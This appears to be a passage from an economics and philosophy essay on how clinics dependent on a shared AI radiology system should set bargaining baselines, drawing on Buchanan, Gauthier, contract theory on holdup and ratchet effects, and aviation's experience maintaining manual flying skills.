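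Buchanan begins with two people who have no law between them. After everything they spend on stealing and on defending themselves, the stronger ends up with 10 units and the weaker with 2. They agree to disarm, which saves them 10 units, and they split the saving equally, so that one has 15 and the other 7. Years later the stronger one comes to believe that without the agreement they would now do equally well, with 6 each. He may then volunteer to accept 13 and let the other have 9, because he would rather give up 2 units than risk the whole arrangement. (A completely fresh bargain under the Nash solution would give them 11 each, so he concedes half of what he might lose.)

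Buchanan argues that people are more likely to respect an agreement if it gives them roughly what they could expect from negotiating again. As the terms drift away from those expectations, more people break the rules, and the community must either spend more on enforcement or change the terms. Buchanan denies that this makes existing arrangements good, but he writes that "we start from here", so any improvement has to begin with them.

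For the clinics, this reasoning favours the exit baseline, because an even split no longer matches the 33 and 67 that a new bargain would produce. The change in strength helps the weaker party in Buchanan's example, but here it hurts the clinic that has become dependent.

Buchanan expected people who live by their abilities to have less to fear from renegotiation than people who live off property, because a capable person takes her abilities with her. He allowed for exceptions, such as a concertmaster whose skill would be worthless without an orchestra. A radiologist who has stopped reading X-rays unaided is another exception, and growing dependence on AI would make such exceptions common.

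### Gauthier: take out the gains from harming others

David Gauthier thought Buchanan had chosen the wrong starting point. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects beginning the bargaining from whatever people would have if they didn't cooperate, since one of them may owe his position to theft. He also rejects John Harsanyi's proposal to begin from the threat point, which reflects the harm each could do to the other. His version of the Lockean proviso rules out bettering oneself by making someone else worse off. The parties can bargain fairly only after they remove such gains.

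Suppose Buchanan's two people would grow 12 and 10 units if neither stole from the other. Gauthier would start from 12 and 10, which already add up to the 22 units they have in peacetime. Under the agreement for 15 and 7, the weaker person gives the stronger one 3 units a year in exchange for not being robbed.

The disagreement comes from different views of rights. Buchanan thinks an agreement creates rights, so there are none to violate before it is made. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints?* that, for Gauthier, rights come first and the agreement is built on them. Lehning quotes Gauthier's reason: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

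### Which agreement would last

Buchanan and Gauthier each claim that their starting point makes agreements more stable. Buchanan expects trouble from a party that has grown stronger but still lives under the old terms, while Gauthier expects it from the victim of earlier coercion. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes his imagined reply to someone who seizes the products of Gauthier's labour and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Gauthier argues that without the proviso, cooperation tends to depend on ideology, history or one side's better technology, and may collapse when these change.

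Buchanan's argument supports clinic B's case less strongly than it first appears to. Under an even split, B has a reason to ask for more, but as in the limited-commitment models described earlier, it needs to be given more only if it would otherwise leave. Keeping B in the arrangement requires giving it at least 44, not 67.

Gauthier's argument also has a weakness: a sufficiently dependent victim can do little about an unfair agreement. A will put up with 33 if its alternative is 10. It might withhold data that the shared system needs, or quietly rebuild its department so that it can leave later. But the more A depends on the system, the less it can risk doing either, and the more stable the unfair agreement becomes. If A deserves protection in that position, the reason has to be fairness.

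Buchanan concedes that self-interest alone gives people no more reason to keep a good bargain than a bad one, because anyone who can break the rules unpunished gains either way. People restrain themselves partly for moral reasons, and he expects those reasons to weaken as the terms of the bargain drift. Stability therefore depends in part on what people consider fair. They do seem to care how someone came to have a strong position. In Morita and Servátka's study, buyers offered slightly less to sellers who had chosen a strong position. None of those sellers had harmed anyone, but the result suggests that people don't simply accept current bargaining positions, which Buchanan's approach would require.

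### Which starting point is fair

The best case for Buchanan's approach is that the present is the only starting point everyone can see. People will never agree on what would have happened in a world without theft, or on what clinic A would be earning if it had never joined. They can at least ask whether everybody prefers the proposed terms to their current ones.

However, a rule that accepts current positions also rewards people for changing them. An exit baseline, for example, rewards the provider for weakening A's alternative. Gauthier's proviso removes that reward. Accuracy matters more than convenience here, because an uncertain estimate of A's loss is better than a precise figure that the provider can lower.

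The proviso is harder to apply to dependence than to theft. Gauthier decides whether one person has made another worse off by asking how the other would do in the first person's absence. A would be earning 44 if the provider had always been absent, but would earn 10 if it left tomorrow. The proviso was written for people who meet as strangers, for whom the two baselines are the same, so it needs a further rule for people who have already spent years together. Gauthier's concern with advantage-taking favours the baseline of 44, because a baseline of 10 would let the provider benefit from a loss it helped to cause.

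The proviso may also give people fewer rights than Gauthier hoped. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that it leaves everyone free to use things but gives them little protection when others interfere with that use. On this reading, A is free to run its own department but may have no complaint if the provider hires away the radiologists A would need.

### Alternatives taken and alternatives given up

A lost its alternative because it closed its own department, though the argument so far has treated the loss as something that happened to A. B may reasonably ask why anyone else should make up for the loss.

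Zimmerman argues that it matters how someone came to have only bad options. Suppose a man is kidnapped and left on an island, where the kidnapper and another factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, offer him equally terrible jobs. The man would rather take either job than starve, and both employers are exploiting him. But according to Zimmerman, only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper is keeping him from the better jobs on the mainland. Similarly, someone who buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous price coerces him, while someone who happens to own the last of it after an accident destroys the rest merely exploits him.

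A provider that uses exclusive contracts to keep a rival system out is like the buyer of the penicillin, while one that becomes the only supplier because an independent firm closed for its own reasons is like the owner of the last doses. Intentions may also matter. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors. One brings a serious charge because he can prove it, and later thinks of offering a plea bargain. The other brings a weak charge to frighten the accused into accepting a bargain. Zimmerman thinks that only the second makes a coercive offer. Similarly, a provider might advise A to close its department because it thinks the department wastes money, or because it plans to raise the fee afterwards.

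The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over whether offers can coerce may be largely about words, since the coercion lies in whatever keeps the person from a better position. A can therefore object to the exclusive contracts as soon as the provider signs them, without waiting for a high fee.

None of the victims in Zimmerman's examples gave up his own alternative. But a man might leave his lifejacket on shore to save space, fall into the water, and meet a sailor who will rescue him only in exchange for his life savings. The sailor didn't take the lifejacket, so he hasn't coerced anyone. But Zimmerman thinks a promise made to such a rescuer probably doesn't bind, and it is hard to see why the man's carelessness should change that. So a rescuer's terms can be unfair even to someone who is responsible for needing help.

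Wertheimer's later book, *Exploitation* (1996), deals with bargains like this one, in which both sides gain but one still takes unfair advantage of the other. He suggests judging the terms by the price a competitive market would produce. If the full cost of supplying the system, including development, is 5 a year for each clinic, competing providers would charge about 5 whether a clinic could earn 44 without the system or only 10. If one provider charged A more because A was desperate, another would undercut it. The cost may be hard to establish when a few very expensive models serve millions of users, but the test does not require knowing what A would have earned without the system.

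The test is also hard to defend if the provider is free not to deal with A at all. A prefers paying 30 to losing the system, so it is hard to see how offering those terms could be worse than offering nothing. This is a real puzzle if the provider is a passing stranger, but if it encouraged A to depend on it, its freedom to walk away is part of A's complaint.

A's responsibility therefore matters less in setting the fee than in deciding who should bear the loss if the system disappears. If A knowingly took the risk of closing its department to save money, its claim that B should restore its old income is weak. B kept its own department, and insuring A for free would encourage other clinics to take the same risk. But this argument applies only if A knew what it was risking, and a clinic whose staff overestimate how well they work without AI may not realise how much it has already lost. Agreeing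 to close a department also doesn't commit A to paying whatever price is charged afterwards.

Often both sides have contributed to the loss. Suppose A closes its department while a rival system is available from which it could earn 38, and the provider then keeps that rival out of the market. The closure alone would have reduced A's outside option by 6, from 44 to 38. The provider's conduct alone would not have reduced it, because A would still have had its department. Together they reduced it by 34. A could have protected itself by being more careful, but that does not excuse the provider. A accepted an alternative of 38, and the provider took that alternative away. On this view A should bear the loss of 6, and it has a good claim against the provider for the other 28.

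## Frozen, recomputed and mixed baselines compared

Deciding who should bear A's loss doesn't settle how to write the guarantee. A contract also has to work in years when the system earns less than expected, or when one clinic gets a better offer. The clinics could choose among six rules:

1. Freeze the baseline at entry, which gives 40 for each clinic.
2. Index the entry level to the earnings of similar clinics outside the system. This estimates the never-joined path and now gives 44 each.
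3. Recompute the baseline every year at exit value, which gives 10 for A and 44 for B.
4. Recompute it, but ignore losses that the system caused. A's baseline is then 44 again.
5. Take the higher of the entry and exit values, which gives 40 and 44.
6. Recompute it, but keep real alternatives alive. Suppose that spending 8 a year on part of A's old department would hold A's exit value at 34.

Rules 2 and 4 give the same baseline today but can give different ones. If A's radiologists had learned enough from the system to earn 47 alone, rule 4 would give A a baseline of 47, while the index would still give 44.

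The table shows the Nash split for A and B under each rule, today and after two possible changes.

| Rule | Today, total of 100 | Total falls to 70 | B could earn 55 by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 50 and 50 | Baselines add up to 80 | 50 and 50, so B leaves |
| Indexed entry | 50 and 50 | Baselines add up to 88 | 50 and 50, so B leaves |
| Exit | 33 and 67 | 18 and 52 | 27.5 and 72.5 |
| Exit, ignoring losses from the system | 50 and 50 | Baselines add up to 88 | 44.5 and 55.5 |
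| Higher of entry and exit | 48 and 52 | Baselines add up to 84 | 42.5 and 57.5 |
| Exit, with A's alternative kept alive | 45 and 55 | Baselines add up to 78 | 39.5 and 60.5 |

In the last row, someone also has to pay the 8.

### When the system earns too little

Suppose the system becomes more expensive to run, which cuts the total to 70 and leaves the clinics' alternatives unchanged. The entry baselines add up to 80, so the clinics can't both have what the contract promised. If they share the shortfall equally, each gets 35, and B leaves because it can earn 44 alone. Giving B enough to stay leaves at most 26 for A. Someone else would have to add 14 a year to bring A up to 40, so a frozen promise needs a backer whose income doesn't depend on the same system.

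The exit rule avoids this problem, giving A 18 and B 52, which both prefer to leaving. But two clinics that had never joined would now earn 88 between them. These two stay in a system worth 70 only because A's department has gone. If A had kept its exit value of 34, they could earn 78 apart and would separate, leaving A with 34 instead of 18. The exit rule is easy to satisfy here because it no longer reflects that the system has become a bad deal.

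A frozen baseline can also give a false alarm. If the total fell because demand for X-rays dropped by 30% everywhere, clinics outside the system would be earning about 31 each. The entry baselines would still add up to 80, so the system would wrongly appear not to be worth having. Indexing the baselines would lower their sum to 62, and each clinic would get 35. Indexing is therefore the better form of freezing, provided that enough comparable clinics remain outside the system to supply the estimate.

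### When one clinic gets a better offer

Now suppose the total is back at 100 and B could earn 55 by leaving. If the contract requires a split of 50 each, B leaves, A's earnings drop to 10, and the two clinics together make 65 instead of 100. The higher-of rule prevents this by setting baselines of 40 and 55 and splitting the remaining 5, so A gets 42.5 and B gets 57.5.

That rule breaks down once B could earn more than 60. At 65, the baselines add up to 105, although the clinics would make only 75 apart. To keep B, A would have to accept 35 or less. A higher-of contract therefore needs a clause that lowers A's baseline by just enough to keep B in. The contract also encourages excessive reliance, because A's exit value has no effect until it passes 40, so A has no reason to maintain its department.

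The exit rule has the opposite effect. If A spends 8 a year to hold its exit value at 34, its share rises from 33 to 45, or 37 after the cost. A gains 4, B loses 12, and the system produces nothing extra. B would do better to offer A 40 in return for letting the department close, since B would then keep 60 instead of 55. But B could go back to offering 33 once the department had closed, so A will keep spending unless B can commit to paying 40. Under a frozen or indexed baseline, the department would add nothing to A's share, so A would keep it only as protection against the system's failure.

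### Contracts that leave the old terms in place

A frozen baseline can serve as the contract's default, the terms that continue unless the parties agree to change them. MacLeod and Malcomson (1993), in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts*, show that a fixed price can be efficient when switching is costly. The parties renegotiate it only occasionally, sometimes by small amounts. As in Thomas and Worrall's wage contracts, the terms change only when one party could do better elsewhere, and only enough to keep that party from leaving.

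If the clinics start from 50 each and B gets its outside offer of 55, the new split is 45 for A and 55 for B. A's exit value of 10 doesn't enter the calculation. A's share can therefore fall because B's alternatives improve, but not because its own get worse.

Fixed terms also restore the incentive to invest. In an earlier example, a clinic spent 1 on improvements instead of the efficient 4 because it expected the provider to take half their value. With a fixed fee, the clinic keeps the whole gain and spends 4.

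MacLeod and Malcomson find that when both sides invest, the contract needs escalator clauses, which adjust the price automatically so that the parties never have to renegotiate. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, mentions two such devices. One ties the price to a published index, and the other, a most-favoured-customer clause, entitles a buyer to the best price the seller gives anyone.

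The second device, a requirement that the provider charge every clinic the same price, would protect A only if enough other clinics stayed independent. If A and B were the only customers, the provider would drop B and collect 40 from A. If there were six clinics like B for every one like A, a price of 6 would bring in 42 from each group of seven, so the provider would keep the price low. As more clinics become dependent, the clause protects each of them less. Klein adds that all such clauses leave gaps, because the parties cannot foresee every contingency or define performance in terms a court could enforce.

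Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, go further and use the first contract to control later bargaining. The contract specifies what happens if talks fail, and it gives one party all the bargaining power. Suppose the clinics' default is 50 each and a new way of working would raise the total to 110. If B has all the bargaining power, it offers A 50 and keeps 60. A can't do worse than the default, and B has a strong incentive to look for improvements because it keeps all the gain. Aghion and colleagues show that ordinary-looking terms can produce this arrangement. A clause can entitle each party to have the contract carried out as written, and penalties can make delay expensive. A deposit that the holder returns without interest works like a penalty. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a deposit of 240 costs its owner 1 for every month the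 talks continue.

In *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) doubt that a contract can control bargaining this tightly. If a court orders delivery of 5 units when 7 would be better, it generally won't stop the parties from agreeing on 2 more. Expecting further talks, A would refuse B's offer of exactly 50 and hold out for part of the extra 10. Courts may also refuse to enforce heavy penalties.

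Their own solution doesn't restrict later bargaining and relies on choosing the right quantity at the start. Suppose the provider can spend money on tuning the system to A's scanners, and spending i saves it 4√i on every 10,000 readings. A's needs vary but average 10,000 readings a year, so the efficient amount to spend is 4. Once the parties know A's needs, they can change the contracted number and split the gain equally.

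| Readings in the contract | Provider spends | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 9 | 3 |

If the contract specifies no readings, A captures half of every saving when the two sides bargain, so the provider spends too little. If it specifies 20,000, A must pay to be released from readings it doesn't need. That payment includes half of what the provider would have saved on them, so the provider is paid for savings that never happen and spends too much. At 10,000, the two errors cancel, even if one side turns out to be the stronger bargainer. This makes such a contract attractive when dependence may shift bargaining power later.

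The result holds for both parties' investments if courts order performance and costs take a fairly simple form. If courts award damages instead, the contract can give only one side the right incentive.

People may also respect an old contract more than these models assume. *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?* reports a laboratory experiment with 490 participants, whose investments benefited their partners. Participants invested significantly more with an option contract, which gives one side the right to trade on set terms, than with no contract. Standard theory predicted that contracts would be useless if the partners could renegotiate. The paper attributes the higher investment to people treating the first contract as a reference point for what they are owed. A frozen baseline that the parties are free to reopen might therefore still influence a later bargain.

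All of these arrangements end with the contract, so at renewal A bargains from 10 again. A long notice period would help more than a long fixed term. In the earlier example, A needed three years to rebuild before it could earn 44 again. If the provider had to give three years' notice, A could hire and retrain while the system still read its X-rays, and would have a working department by the time the service ended.

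### How resetting a baseline changes behaviour

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes a problem with basing targets on recent results, a practice he calls almost universal in economic planning. An enterprise that does well this year earns a reward now but faces a harder target next year, so it may hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An American worker quoted in a 1931 study had learned "never to work at anything like full capacity", because superiors came to expect whatever they got.

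Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, estimated how much ratcheting, or raising goals after good performance, reduced sales at Chile's largest drinks company. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of its sales units set each salesperson's goals, and some raised them much more sharply than others after a good month. The company then moved everyone to a single published formula. By comparing salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted to different degrees, the researchers found that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from average to high.

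They estimate the gain from abolishing ratcheting at 34% to 39%, but treat this as an upper limit because no firm can credibly promise to ignore what it knows. Even the new formula uses past sales. Its weights add up to one, so an extra unit sold this month still raises later goals by a total of one unit.

Resetting the baseline to the previous year's results would have a similar effect. If the system had one exceptional year worth 120 and each clinic received 60, the next year's baselines would add up to 120, while a normal year's total is 100. Whoever controlled the accounts would have reason to hide the good year or spread its gains over several years.

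With a frozen baseline, A is tempted to inflate its earnings only once, before it joins. Each unit it adds to its earnings in the year before joining raises its share by half a unit in every later year. An index built from other clinics' earnings also avoids annual manipulation, because A can do little to change it.

Ratchet effects don't always occur. Bojilov and colleagues mention a study of farm contracts that found none, possibly because farmers and landowners had plenty of other partners. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) reports an experiment in which the effect was substantial without competition and nearly vanished with it, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Recomputed baselines would therefore do the least harm to clinics that can easily go elsewhere, which also least need a guarantee.

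### Who enforces a frozen floor

In the first year, A can enforce its own baseline by leaving. Three years later, A's threat to leave is weak, and A needs someone else to enforce the baseline.

Suppose the contract gives A and B 50 each a year, but B pays A only 33. If A takes two years to win in court and the judge orders B to repay the missing 34, B has lost nothing by cheating. If A has only an even chance of suing and winning, B comes out ahead on average. Cheating would then stay profitable unless losing in court also made B forfeit a deposit of at least 34, on top of the repayment. A would have to survive on 33 a year in the meantime.

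Edlin and Reichelstein point out that a contract affects later bargaining only if someone would go to court to enforce it. They suggest setting the price so that one party clearly gains from enforcement, and using an up-front payment to compensate the other. For A this would mean paying more to join in exchange for a low fee later. The contract should also keep the system running on the old terms during a dispute, so that the party that wants a change has to go to court.

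A provider that runs the system on its own computers can cut A off even if the contract forbids it. A court order may come too late, especially for a hospital with emergency patients. An independent operator with a working copy of the system could keep the service going, but few providers of closed models would hand over a copy.

Once the contract has expired, A needs protection that doesn't depend on it. In *Contractual Holdup*, Steven Shavell reviews rules that already limit what people can charge someone who has no choice. They include the doctrines of duress and unconscionability, the law on rescue at sea, and price controls on towing, taxis and sales after emergencies. He suggests that preventing hold-up is a general reason for the state to intervene in new contracts as well as in changes to old ones. A clinic at renewal is in much the same position as a driver whose car has been towed.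 But if a regulator sets the price limit below the provider's costs, the provider withdraws and A is left with 10.

States that share an AI system have no regulator above them, so a state that relied on a frozen floor would face the commitment problem that Fearon describes. The system could be built to apply the floor itself, but whoever can retrain the system can remove the floor, so working alternatives may be the only lasting protection for states.

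### What it costs to keep an alternative

A working alternative needs no enforcer, because its owner can use it. But it costs money every year, and the 8 that A spends is hard to justify if the alternative serves only as a bargaining tool between the two clinics. Suppose neither clinic knows at the outset which of them will become dependent, and both are as risk-averse as in the earlier risk-sharing example. Each would then value narrowing the eventual split from 33 and 67 to 45 and 55 at about 1.4 a year, which is less than 3 for both clinics combined.

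The provider's fee gives A a stronger reason. If A's exit value is 34 instead of 10, its fee under an equal split of the gains falls from 20 to 8. A saves 12, which is more than the department costs, although the provider loses the same amount.

The department is also valuable if the system disappears. Without the department, A would earn 116 over the four years after losing the system. If a department kept at 34 could return to 44 within a year, A would earn 166 instead. The 8 a year then pays for itself on this ground alone if the chance of losing the system is at least about 16% a year. A clinic that thinks the risk is lower should look for a cheaper safeguard.

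A second supplier may be the best value. If A could earn 38 with a rival system, its fee under an equal split would fall from 20 to 6. Sending a fifth of its X-rays to a rival that is worth 12 a year less would cost A at most 2.4 a year, apart from the initial setup. A rival's worth also tends to rise and fall with the main system's. *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* explains that if a buyer's outside option is high whenever the trade is especially valuable to him, the seller can take less advantage of his need. If growing demand raises the main system's value to A from 50 to 70, the highest fee A would pay rises from 16 to 36 when its only alternative is a department worth 34, but stays at 12 when the alternative is a rival that has also gained 20.

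The rival should run on a different underlying model, and it needs enough customers to stay in business. Each clinic that sends it work keeps it available to the others, so clinics acting separately will probably send too little. Members of a shared system could require each other to send the rival a minimum share of their work.

The ten clinics could also pay for a single fallback team of radiologists, which would need far fewer people on standby than a separate department at each clinic. One clinic could then leave the AI system on its own and rely on the team, which is what matters in bargaining. But the team could not cover all ten clinics if the system failed at all of them at once, and its members would lose their skills too unless they had regular cases to read.

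### Scheduled practice and what aviation has learned

Airlines have tried for years to maintain skills that automated flight rarely requires. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) says every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft manually. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, when the captain judges that conditions allow.

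The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA wants airlines to choose the conditions for manual flying practice carefully and to monitor whether the practice makes flying less precise. Neither regulator's advice is binding.

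Studies of pilots suggest that the kind of practice matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that guides manual steering turned off, yet most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position and noticing failed instruments. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of more than 4,600 feet.

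Manual skills may erode too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual approach. The pilots' level of practice predicted their performance better than their total experience did.

A clinic that copied aviation would therefore need to have radiologists practise spotting shadows on an image, deciding which patients are urgent without the system's ranking, and recognising when the system is wrong. The clinic should also test them, because they may overestimate their own skill. In a study described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill but flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard required for an American airline licence.

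Contract lawyers would probably want a minimum number of unaided hours, such as ten a month. The FAA advises airlines against such quotas unless they rest on validated scientific evidence. A required result would be easier to defend. The guarantee could require A's radiologists to read a fresh set of archived X-rays as accurately as they read X-rays at entry. Like a simulator, this would test them without putting patients at risk. The standard should stay fixed, so that a good result doesn't make the next year's test harder. The results also shouldn't count against individual doctors. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring is one thing that discourages them from flying manually.

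If A earns 50 a year with the system and 44 without it, practising on a tenth of its X-rays unaided costs about 0.6 a year in lost output. Most of the 8 would pay for keeping enough radiologists employed. Airlines avoid that expense because their pilots are in the cockpit anyway. Also, no airline practises manual flying to bargain with the maker of its autopilot.
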